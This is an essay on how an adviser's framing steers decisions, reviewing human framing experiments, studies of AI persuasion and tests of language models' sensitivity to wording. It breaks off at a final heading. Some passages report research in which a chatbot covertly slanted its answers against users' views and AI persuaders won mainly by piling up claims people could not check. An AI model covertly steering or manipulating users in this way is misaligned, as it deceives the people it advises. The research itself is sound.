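# Showing alternative framings and the strongest counterarguments to offset an adviser's framing

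## How an adviser's framing steers a decision, and three ways to counter it

Framing is the way a speaker presents a choice, including which words describe the outcomes, which considerations get the most room, and which are left out. An adviser (a person or AI system that informs or recommends while someone else decides) cannot avoid framing. A surgeon describing an operation has to choose what to mention and how to word it, and so does a chatbot answering a question about pensions. Those choices can change what the other person does even when every sentence is true.

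Lobbyists have long used framing to steer decisions. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a case that the economist Richard Thaler noticed. During a debate over passing card-processing costs on to shoppers, the credit-card industry asked for the price difference to be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge". A shopper with a card pays the same under either label, but a surcharge feels like a loss and a forgone discount feels like a missed gain, and people mind losses more.

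Anyone who builds or evaluates an adviser can try three remedies: show the choice in more than one framing, present the strongest case against the advice, or disclose what the advice left out. Each remedy adds material that can also persuade, so we need experiments to find out whether it weakens, strengthens or has no effect on the adviser's influence.

### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration of framing comes from the same 1981 paper. Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people in the United States, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, with its certain outcome.

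Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die. Under the gamble, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The two programmes were the same as before, but only 22% of these students chose the certain one.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording can move. Describing the options as lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so each survivor is a gain, while describing them as deaths sets it at zero deaths, so each death is a loss. Each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600,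 and people prefer the sure rescue to the gamble. Losing 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so they prefer the gamble to the sure loss. People also give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which strengthens both preferences.

The reversal also appeared among university faculty and physicians, but 50 points is not typical of framing effects. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, the political scientist Druckman (2001) notes that this problem produces one of the strongest framing effects on record, and that small changes can remove it. One team found the effect when they called the problem "medical research" but not when they called it "statistical research". The certain option is also worded one-sidedly, mentioning either the 200 who live or the 400 who die, but never both.

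### Wording, emphasis and omission

The disease problem is an example of equivalency framing, which means describing the same facts in different but logically equivalent words, such as "95% employment" and "5% unemployment". The descriptions don't have to contrast gains with losses. Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a vaccine that cut the risk of infection from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it fully protected against one of two equally likely strains.

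Emphasis framing stresses some relevant considerations over others. In Druckman's example, a speaker can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety, and people's opinion of the rally can depend on which they hear. In another example, people tended to support more spending on the poor when they heard that it would help poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they heard that it would raise taxes.

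An adviser can steer a decision by omission, leaving out a relevant consideration. Suppose an official advises a mayor to permit a rally without mentioning that people were injured at the last one. If the mayor has not heard about the injuries, she cannot weigh them in her decision.

Only equivalency framing breaks preference invariance, the basic rule of rational choice that a person's preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of the description. Equivalent wordings carry the same information, so a person whose preference changes with the wording can give no reason for the change. As Druckman points out, it would be nonsense to say that avoiding 5% unemployment had become more important than securing 95% employment. Someone who turns against the rally after hearing about public safety does have a reason, because safety now seems more important than speech. The mayor's preferences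 are also consistent, and her decision may be sensible given what the official told her.

So emphasis and omission need a different test. One that Druckman discusses is whether people end up with preferences they would not hold if they had the best available information. The official's silence about the injuries could easily fail this test. If an emphasis frame works only by making one idea come to mind more readily, people will follow whatever they heard last, and anyone can manipulate them. But Druckman reviews experiments by Nelson, Oxley and their colleagues in which participants consciously weighed how much each consideration mattered. Druckman concludes that citizens mostly use frames competently. Someone with a single adviser is in a weaker position, though, because in politics there is usually a rival party with its own frame.

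### The remedies

An adviser can counter equivalency framing with both-frames presentation, which gives the gain and loss versions of one choice together, such as "200 people will live and 400 will die." The case for it starts from Tversky and Kahneman's observation that people are normally unaware of alternative framings and would not want their preferences to depend on them. "Counterframe" is a broader term for any second framing that someone shows to offset the first, so it also covers a paragraph on public safety that follows one on free speech.

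A steelman is the strongest version of a view that one does not hold or is not recommending. The official who favours the rally would have to write the case for banning it as well as a capable opponent would. This is harder than adding a second framing, and the person doing it already favours the other side.

Omission disclosure means stating which relevant considerations the advice left out. It can be a single line, such as "This advice leaves out policing costs and the injuries at the last rally." The mayor then knows what to ask about, even if the line contains no argument.

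A remedy for one kind of steering can leave the others uncorrected. For example, a patient who reads both the survival and the mortality figures for an operation still won't learn from them about a drug treatment the surgeon never mentioned.

### Frame gap and net shift

Two numbers are useful for keeping track of an adviser's influence. The frame gap is the difference in choices between people who got opposite framings of the same question. The net shift is how far advised people, averaged over the framings, end up from comparable people who had no advice. If a share *p*₁ of people choose some option under one framing, *p*₂ under the opposite framing and *p*₀ without advice, then:

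$$\text{frame gap} = |p_1 - p_2| \qquad \text{net shift} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} - p_0$$

In the disease problem, the frame gap is 72 − 22 = 50 points. The net shift cannot be calculated because the experiment had no adviser and no unadvised group for comparison.

A remedy can reduce the frame gap while increasing the net shift. Suppose that half of unadvised people would choose a treatment, compared with 70% under one of an adviser's framings and 30% under the other. The frame gap is 40 points and the net shift is zero. If the adviser then adds a remedy and the percentages become 75% and 70%, the frame gap falls to 5 points but the net shift rises to 22.5.

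Something similar happened when Druckman gave some students the disease problem and gave others a version that replaced the names "Program A" and "Program B" with the names of the two main American political parties. The last two columns below are calculated from the percentages Druckman reports.

| Label on the certain programme | Chose it, "saved" wording | Chose it, "die" wording | Frame gap | Average |
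|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 68% | 24% | 44 points | 46% |
| Student's own party | 74% | 59% | 15 points | 66.5% |
| Opposing party | 29% | 18% | 11 points | 23.5% |

The party labels removed most of the frame gap, but they also moved the average by more than 20 points towards whichever programme carried the student's own party label. If we treat the label as a kind of advice and the unlabelled version as no advice, that movement is the net shift. Each group had only 50 to 65 students, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But anyone who looked only at the frame gap would have concluded that the labels solved the problem. Druckman asked whether one form of incompetence had simply replaced another, since people who rely on party cues are less swayed by arbitrary wording but may expose themselves to manipulation by the party.

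### Questions without an answer key

Framing can lead people to choose a provably worse option. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 students made two choices side by side. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most of them (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite pair, which is better whatever happens because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When 86 other students saw each pair already combined, all of them chose the better one.

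The disease problem can't be resolved this way. A person who answers the two wordings differently and then sees them together learns that one answer must change, but the problem doesn't determine which. Tversky and Kahneman compare the change in wording to a walk in the mountains, where the relative heights of the peaks seem to change as the walker moves. Unlike the peaks, which have true heights, preferences have no standard to check them against.

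Every remedy for framing is hard to evaluate on questions of value. On a factual question, researchers can compare people's answers with the truth and work out whom the adviser misled. If the question is whether a town should allow a rally, or how many certain survivors to give up for a chance to save everyone, researchers can see that people changed their answers but not whether they changed them for the worse.

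An extreme version of the problem arises in a proposal by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*, sets out three phases for humanity: first make the risk of existential catastrophe low and keep it low, then hold a "Long Reflection", then achieve humanity's potential. The passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection* describes people taking their time during the reflection to work out what they truly want and which future would be best. MacAskill suggested in 2018 that this might mean ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Estimates are now much shorter. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, quotes a newer account from the research organisation Forethought, which says superintelligent AI could make the process short in calendar time. Torges's impression is that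 thinkers in the field now take weeks or months seriously.

A reflection that short would rely heavily on AI advisers to supply the arguments. Torges objects that reflection involves both learning facts, which AI can speed up enormously, and changing what people value, which Torges thinks happens at a human pace. This distinction also matters for framing, because evidence will eventually contradict a slanted account of the facts. If an adviser's wording, emphasis and omissions always favored the same side of moral questions, people might simply come to agree, and from the outside this would look like a successful reflection.

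According to a summary of an interview by Wiblin, MacAskill prefers AI that helps users reflect on their values and does not promote a particular moral view. That seems a sensible aim, but it does not eliminate framing, because an adviser with no moral view to promote still has to choose its words and what to present first.

### How far AI can move opinions

This matters more because AI systems are good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, and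 competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control conversation, an AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

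This complicates the remedies, because they all make advice longer. If readers respond to quantity, a steelman with ten good claims for the other side might offset the adviser's framing. But a long answer that looks balanced might also just make the adviser more convincing. These experiments can't show which effect to expect, because the AI argued for one side throughout.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about long-run public opinion, but it does little to help a patient who has to decide about surgery this week.

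There are serious reasons to doubt that such results tell us much about persuasion outside studies. In November 2026 Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI persuasion in the American midterm elections and found almost none. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads, and the polls then underestimated the Democrats. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT had mostly failed to find an audience. Participants in a study have already agreed to sit and read, and Tadepalli argues that persuaders in real politics lack this advantage. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise counts getting people's attention among several bottlenecks, and thinks that changing a view someone already holds is harder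 still. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, and rates AI's ability to persuade, broadly understood, somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional.

The election evidence is weaker than it looks, since AI-made ads differ from conversations and many other factors affect elections. The argument about attention is stronger, but Tadepalli limits it to politics and social media, and it does not apply well to advice. Someone who asks an adviser a question is already attentive and probably trusts the adviser to some degree, so advice is more like the study conditions than like a campaign text.

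A field experiment from the same month comes closer to the case of a slanted adviser. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, that chatbot had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Covert slant therefore appears to have very little effect on users who already hold a view when the subject comes up only in passing. The experiment did not test people who arrive undecided, ask directly and act on the answer.

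## Checking whether the adviser's own advice changes with the wording

Users frame their own questions. A patient who dreads an operation may ask about the chance that it fails, while a more hopeful patient may ask about the chance that it works. If an AI adviser gives them different recommendations on the same odds, each patient's framing is shaping the advice. Showing the answer in both framings would do little to fix this, because the recommendation would still depend on how the patient asked. So it makes sense to test the adviser for this problem before adding any remedy.

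*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on serious decisions. It used 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, each with four different odds of a good outcome, from 20% to 80%. With neutral, gain and loss wordings, this made 2,880 prompts. A gain wording might mention an 80% chance of success, and the matching loss wording a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action, and each prompt contained only one wording.

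The answer differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.63% of cases were reversals between yes and no, so anyone who checked only for reversals would have missed almost all of the changes. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". The loss wording made the models warier, whereas in the disease problem it pushed people towards the gamble. This is probably because the disease problem describes both programmes as losses, including the sure one, while here the loss wording describes only the risky action.

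Three raters who did not know which wording had produced which answer also rated the answers to the loss wording as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23).

### The rewording test

Anyone with access to an adviser can run a small version of this test:

1. Write neutral, gain and loss versions of one question, keeping every other fact the same. The neutral version is the hardest, since mentioning only the 80% success rate already favours success. Giving both figures avoids this.
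2. Ask each version in a fresh session, with any memory of earlier chats turned off. Otherwise the model can match its second answer to its first.
3. Vary the order of the options and their labels.
4. Ask each version several times, to see how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.
5. Compare the recommendations, and also any probabilities and how strongly the adviser puts them.
6. If the advice is unstable, tell the user how. For example: "I recommended the operation when your question gave the success rate, but I was unsure when it gave the failure rate."

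The fourth step is easy to skip, and skipping it can make framing look much worse than it is. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in a positive and a negative wording, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers agreed about what the trials showed in only 72.0% of pairs. But when the researchers simply asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed in only 76.2% of pairs. The useful number is therefore a difference:

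$$\text{disagreement due to framing} = D_{\text{opposite wordings}} - D_{\text{same wording}}$$

For Yun and colleagues, the difference was 28.0 − 23.8 = 4.2 points. For Zhang and colleagues, it was 34.3 − 7.1 = 27.2 points when they repeated their questions in a more conversational style with three of the models. The results may differ partly because Yun's models had to summarise evidence they were given, while Zhang's had to recommend something.

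Tests in fresh sessions can miss what happens in a long chat. When Yun and colleagues also simulated patients who kept pressing the same view over four messages, the framing difference was 7.7 points, compared with 3.0 for single questions. An adviser meant for long conversations needs to be tested in long conversations as well.

The third step matters because models react to details that have nothing to do with framing. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. Such reactions can also lead researchers to blame the wrong cause. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), in which the models' moral advice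 depended on whether the question pointed to "yes" or "no", while people's answers did not. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) argues that this kind of bias involves no shift in moral judgement.

How often a model's answers to two opposite wordings conflict is easier to interpret than how often it gets every wording right. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, tested nine open models on questions with a correct answer in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one case, a person wants to sue a chain whose local shop has closed, and the model has to classify the problem. The wordings included "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Models that did well on average scored close to zero when they had to answer every wording of a case correctly. But each yes-or-no case had at least 54 wordings,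 and a model that made random errors on 5% of them would get all 54 right only about 6% of the time.

### When the choice stays the same but the probabilities move

The fifth step calls for comparing probabilities because framing can change them substantially even when the choice stays the same. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, studied Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities for other software to use. In a version of Tversky and Kahneman's framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of responses under the gain wording and 97% under the loss wording. Yet the loss wording raised the probability it gave the risky option by 34 points on average, and its confidence fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%. The framing will matter if a program acts on those probabilities, or if a slightly different case is close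 enough for the shift to change the choice.

When the researchers then edited the scenario, the effect reversed. The loss wording now lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points, and Jev chose the certain option every time. A result from one famous problem may not predict even the direction of the effect in another, so it is safer to test an adviser on questions from its actual job.

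### More information helps some models

Framing may matter only because test questions are so short. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let six models read more before choosing. Each scenario offered a safe option that kept a third of 600 people, hectares or other units, and a gamble that kept all or none. There were seven information cards, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case, and the models could open either none or up to two, three or four of them. The researchers started a new conversation for each of 11,519 choices, shuffled the options, and wrote every scenario in both gain and loss framings.

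The table gives the frame gap in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and average the two framings.

| Model | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards | Safe choices, no cards | Safe choices, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 | 69% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 | 80% | 97% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 | 63% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 | 84% | 95% |
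| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 | 45% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 | 53% | 67% |

Cards reduced the gap in most cases, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points whenever they were given cards. GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

The last two columns are a reason to doubt even the good results. Every model moved towards the safe option, and Chandramouli and Gernand point out that most of the cards argued against the gamble. If a model picks the safe option nearly every time, its frame gap has to be small. GPT-4.1 may have become less sensitive to wording, or the cards may only have made it favour the safe option. Telling these apart would require cards balanced between the two options. The models also answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them, which may explain part of the initial drop.

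### Do reasoning models escape?

Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but they cite a study that did. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between money gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose largely by expected payoff, and neither gain-loss framing nor the order of the options affected their choices much. Conversational models were highly sensitive to both, and more sensitive to framing than the people were. Comparisons between open models from the same family suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes this difference.

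This is hard to reconcile with the results on high-stakes advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, and Zhang and colleagues found that its recommendation changed with the framing in 32.6% of cases, and GPT-5's in 33.4%. The most likely explanation is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, and a model that works out the expected payoffs will get the same answer under either wording. No such calculation can settle whether a 60% chance of success justifies leaving a job, because that depends on how much the person can bear to lose, which the model has to assume. Zhang and colleagues also allowed "uncertain" as an answer, which gave the models another way to change their response.

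Gemini's result is not settled, since its rate fell to 14.1% on 32 scenarios in conversational wording. But most requests for advice resemble the job question more than the gambles, so developers shouldn't assume a reasoning model will pass. These models are also no longer the strongest available, which is another reason to test the adviser actually in use.

### Making the model consider the other framing

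The simplest fix is to give the model both probabilities, so that "an 80% chance of success" becomes "an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of not succeeding". Zhang and colleagues found that this cut the share of recommendations that changed with the wording from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when they repeated a question word for word. Telling the model to work out the complementary probability and ignore the framing only reduced the share to 22.8%. The first fix shows both frames to a model, and whether showing them to people works is a separate question.

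Many questions contain no probability to complete. For these, *DEFRAME* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) presents a method in which the model first answers as usual, then rewrites the question in the opposite framing. The model uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently, and revises its first answer to follow the guideline. This takes four model calls instead of one.

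Lim and colleagues built DeFrame to reduce social bias and tested it on questions about stereotypes, where a model might agree that men are more rational but not that women are more emotional. On the BBQ benchmark, it cut the average bias of eight small open models by 93% and the difference in bias between framings by 92%. A method can reduce average bias without reducing the difference between framings. In Llama 3.1 8B, asking only for a revised answer cut the gender bias score from 4.8 to 0.3 but widened the difference between framings from 3.9 to 5.1. The full method reduced that difference to 2.5.

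It is unclear how far this carries over to advice. The correct answer to the BBQ questions used here is always "unknown", because the scenario leaves out the key fact, so a model that becomes more willing to say "unknown" will look both fairer and more consistent. An adviser that did the same would give consistent answers, but they wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to make models consistent by tying each model to its own stated values. They reworded dilemmas in ethics, medical triage, law and personal relationships to favour the option the model had not picked. For example, a post "with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". The facts may not stay the same in that example, which is closer to emphasis framing. Such value-laden rewordings flipped 36% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model,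 compared with 18% to 22% for plain paraphrases.

Their method, VALIGN, changes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. The researchers first ask the model which values guide its decisions and extract a direction *w* from its hidden state at that point. They then compare hidden states for plain and reworded scenarios to find the four directions *v*ᵢ that respond most to urgency and vividness. When the model faces a new decision, an added instruction tells it to step back and rely on its core values. VALIGN also pushes the hidden state *h* towards the values and removes the parts that respond to framing:

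$$h^* = h + \alpha w, \qquad h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4} (h^* \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

Here *α* sets the strength of the push. Across all the types of framing, flipped decisions fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral 7B. These are real improvements, but many decisions still flip. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have.

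Hwang and colleagues also report that instructing the models to be objective raised flips to between 50% and 53%. Random answers would flip about that often with two options, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general. Zhang's instruction did help somewhat, but it is risky to rely on a line in the prompt asking for objectivity without testing it.

### Consistent advice can still be slanted

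An adviser that recommends surgery to everyone passes the rewording test because its frame gap is zero, but its net shift could be very large. Jev gave a real example of a consistent error when Imperatrice and colleagues asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev got the well-known version of this problem right in all 500 responses, but it got an edited version wrong in all 500, whatever the order of the answers, with confidence of about 95%.

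Making an adviser consistent also means deciding which answer it should give, and, as with the disease problem, a conflict between two answers doesn't settle which one should change. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that correcting a bias always involves such a choice, so removing a model's cognitive biases doesn't make it neutral. They also doubt that removing these biases is always desirable, since a physician may choose a positive framing to give a patient hope. That is a fair point about a physician who knows the patient, but a weak defence of a chatbot whose advice depends on how the patient happened to phrase the question, because nobody chose that framing for the patient's benefit.

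Researchers can detect a slant that stays the same under every wording only by comparing the advice with an outside standard, such as the truth or the choices people make without advice. On political topics, they can also give the adviser matching requests from opposite sides.

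## Showing the gain and loss versions together

Zhang and colleagues found that wording had almost no effect on AI models' advice once a question gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure. This works less well on people. Seeing both versions usually reduces the effect of wording but often doesn't eliminate it, and the combined version can itself bias their choices toward one option.

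### Half-finished descriptions

The disease problem describes both possible outcomes of the gamble but only part of the certain programme's outcome, either the 200 people who will be saved or the 400 who will die. People therefore compare a mixed option with one that looks purely good in the gain version and purely bad in the loss version.

DeKay and Dou, in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, turn this observation into arithmetic. Each description gets a valence score *V*: +1 if it mentions only the good side of an option, −1 if it mentions only the bad side, and 0 if it mentions both. The pull towards the gamble is the difference between the two options' scores, and the predicted framing effect is half the difference between the pulls in the loss and gain versions:

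$$\text{pull} = V_{\text{gamble}} - V_{\text{certain}} \qquad \text{predicted effect} = \frac{\text{pull}_{\text{loss}} - \text{pull}_{\text{gain}}}{2}$$

In the standard gain version, the certain programme scores +1 and the gamble 0, so the pull toward the gamble is 0 − 1 = −1. In the standard loss version, the certain programme scores −1 and the gamble 0, so the pull is 0 − (−1) = +1. The predicted effect is half the difference between the two pulls, (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1. This is the unit for everything else.

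The complete descriptions "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" and "200 people will not die and 400 people will die" both score 0. Both pulls are then 0, so the predicted framing effect is also 0. If incomplete descriptions fully explained the framing effect, completing them would make it disappear.

DeKay and Dou tested this with 906 people recruited online and 521 students. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, who were chosen to resemble the census on most characteristics but were better educated. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and saw all four in the same framing. The table shows how often people in the largest sample took the gamble. Its descriptions come from the 600-person disease problem,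 and the other scenarios followed the same pattern with different numbers.

| Framing | Certain option | Gamble | Pull | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, standard | 200 saved | both outcomes | −1 | 23.8% |
| Loss, standard | 400 die | both outcomes | +1 | 47.5% |
| Gain, complete | 200 saved, 400 not saved | both outcomes | 0 | 25.0% |
| Loss, complete | 200 do not die, 400 die | both outcomes | 0 | 34.9% |
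| Gain, one-sided | 200 saved | 2/3 chance none saved | −2 | 11.3% |
| Loss, one-sided | 400 die | 1/3 chance none die | +2 | 82.3% |

The last two rows show how much an adviser could shift people's choices just by selecting which halves to mention. The gap between them is 71 points, three times the standard gap. The selection can also reverse the usual effect. 62.0% took the gamble when the gain version mentioned only the 400 people not saved and the gamble's chance of saving everyone, compared with 20.7% when the loss version mentioned only the 200 who would not die and the gamble's chance of killing everyone.

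When both options were described completely, the gap fell from 23.7 points to 9.9. Across the three samples, the effect with complete descriptions was about half as large as with the standard ones, and it was statistically significant in the two larger samples. The student result is weak evidence either way, because only 38 students saw the complete versions. Only 97 people saw them in the first two samples combined, so DeKay showed them to 477 people in the replication and still found the effect.

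This was surprising because earlier studies had usually found that complete descriptions eliminated the effect. DeKay points out that those studies typically had fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions and that most took place outside the United States. One of them showed people videos of balls rolling down tracks. The larger experiment is better evidence, at least about American adults answering hypothetical questions. It also rules out the possibility that people were just favouring whichever option came first. The earlier two samples always saw the certain option first, but the replication varied the order and found the effect both ways.

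### Why finishing the sentence is not enough

The complete versions contain the same facts but use different words. The gain version describes people as saved or not saved, and the loss version describes them as dying or not dying. DeKay's preferred explanation is that a phrase with "not" feels milder than one with "no people". "400 people will not be saved" doesn't sound as bad as "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" doesn't sound as good as "no people will die".

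To quantify this, DeKay shrank the scores of the certain option by a factor *f* and estimated from the choices that *f* = 0.61. The complete certain option then scores 1 − 0.61 = +0.39 in the gain version and −0.39 in the loss version. With the gamble still at 0, the predicted effect is (0.39 − (−0.39)) / 2 = 0.39, or about two-fifths of the standard effect, which is close to what the experiment found. Some agreement is guaranteed, since DeKay fitted *f* to the same choices and had not preregistered this version of the model. A fairer test is that the same value of *f* also accounted for the leftover effect in the two earlier samples.

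A rival explanation of why incomplete descriptions matter is that people read the numbers as minimums. Someone told that 200 people will be saved might reasonably take this to mean *at least* 200, since the speaker hasn't ruled out saving some of the others. Likewise, "400 people will die" might mean at least 400. On this reading, the certain programme is better in the gain version than in the loss version, and people who switch are responding sensibly to what they think they have learned. In its simplest form, this explanation makes exactly the same predictions as the valence scores, so we can't tell from people's choices which is right. Both also have trouble explaining the effect that remains when descriptions are complete. For this explanation, the trouble is that a complete description leaves nothing to guess.

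The two accounts agree that someone writing advice should first state both the gain and the loss. DeKay's explanation also suggests using the plain word for each outcome, as in "200 will live and 400 will die," which avoids negations. This second suggestion is a guess based on the explanation, because each version in the experiment used only gain words or only loss words.

### Restating the whole problem

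An adviser can present the whole problem in one framing and then in the other. Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein (1999) tested something close to this in *Framing Effects in Choices between Multioutcome Life-expectancy Lotteries*. Participants imagined a drug that gave them 20 more years of life, then chose between two additional drugs that might lengthen or shorten that time. One group saw the additional drugs' effects separately, so that some appeared as losses, while another saw only total years, so that every outcome appeared as a gain. A further 100 people saw both presentations before choosing, which in some cases reduced or eliminated the framing effect.

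Reading a problem twice might by itself make people more careful. A researcher would need another group that reads the same framing twice to separate this from the effect of the opposite wording.

There is reason to expect a restatement to do more than completed sentences, although Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the two. A reader can skim past "and 400 people will not be saved" without thinking of those people as deaths, but someone who reads the entire problem again in terms of deaths has to think about it that way, and can hardly miss that the two programmes are the same as before.

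An adviser who states everything as both a gain and a loss gives people twice as much to read, which is reasonable for a decision about surgery but would be tiresome for a question about phone contracts.

### The combined version is not a midpoint

In several medical experiments, people who saw both framings ended up near those who saw only survival figures. If the two framings had equally strong and opposite effects, people who saw both would have ended up halfway between the two single-framing groups.

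In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding and Hypothetical Treatment*, Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) asked 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia to consider preventive surgery. Each person got a graph of how many patients were still alive over time, a graph of how many had died, or both. People who saw only the graph of deaths were less likely to want surgery than those in either of the other groups.

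In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, Peng, He and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern among 404 first-year medical students in China. The students considered a cancer with two treatments. Of 100 people who had surgery, 50 survived the operation and 40 were alive five years later. Of 100 who had radiation, all survived the treatment but only 20 were alive five years later. Some students chose for themselves and others advised a patient. Both groups answered on a scale from 1 (confidently radiation) to 6 (confidently surgery). The midpoints in the last column are calculated from the published averages.

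| Role | Survival only | Both | Mortality only | Midpoint of the single versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 | 2.46 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 | 2.79 |

In both rows the combined version is closer to the survival version. But there were only 63 to 75 students in each group and their answers varied widely, so neither distance from the midpoint is large enough to rule out chance. The pattern is more convincing because it recurs. A systematic review, *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, includes a trial in which people rated a more toxic but more effective treatment. Those who read only the negative framing liked it less than those who read the positive framing or a mixture. DeKay's results point the same way, since completing the loss version cut the share taking the gamble from 47.5% to 34.9%, while completing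 the gain version barely changed it. (Only about 60 people saw each standard version, so the exact split is uncertain.)

An experiment on breast cancer treatment, described in the same review, is a possible exception. It compared a chart of survival alone with one that also showed deaths and their causes. People who saw only survival were less likely to prefer adding chemotherapy to hormone treatment. But the fuller chart gave new information as well as a new framing, so the framing alone may not explain the difference.

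An adviser can't assume that people who see both versions will answer midway between those who see only one, but a tilt towards the survival version isn't necessarily a bias. Armstrong and colleagues found that people who saw survival curves, alone or with mortality curves, answered questions about the graphs more accurately than people who saw only mortality curves. If people misread the mortality curves when they see them alone, adding survival curves should correct some of those mistakes and so move answers towards the survival version.

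### Framing and advice to others

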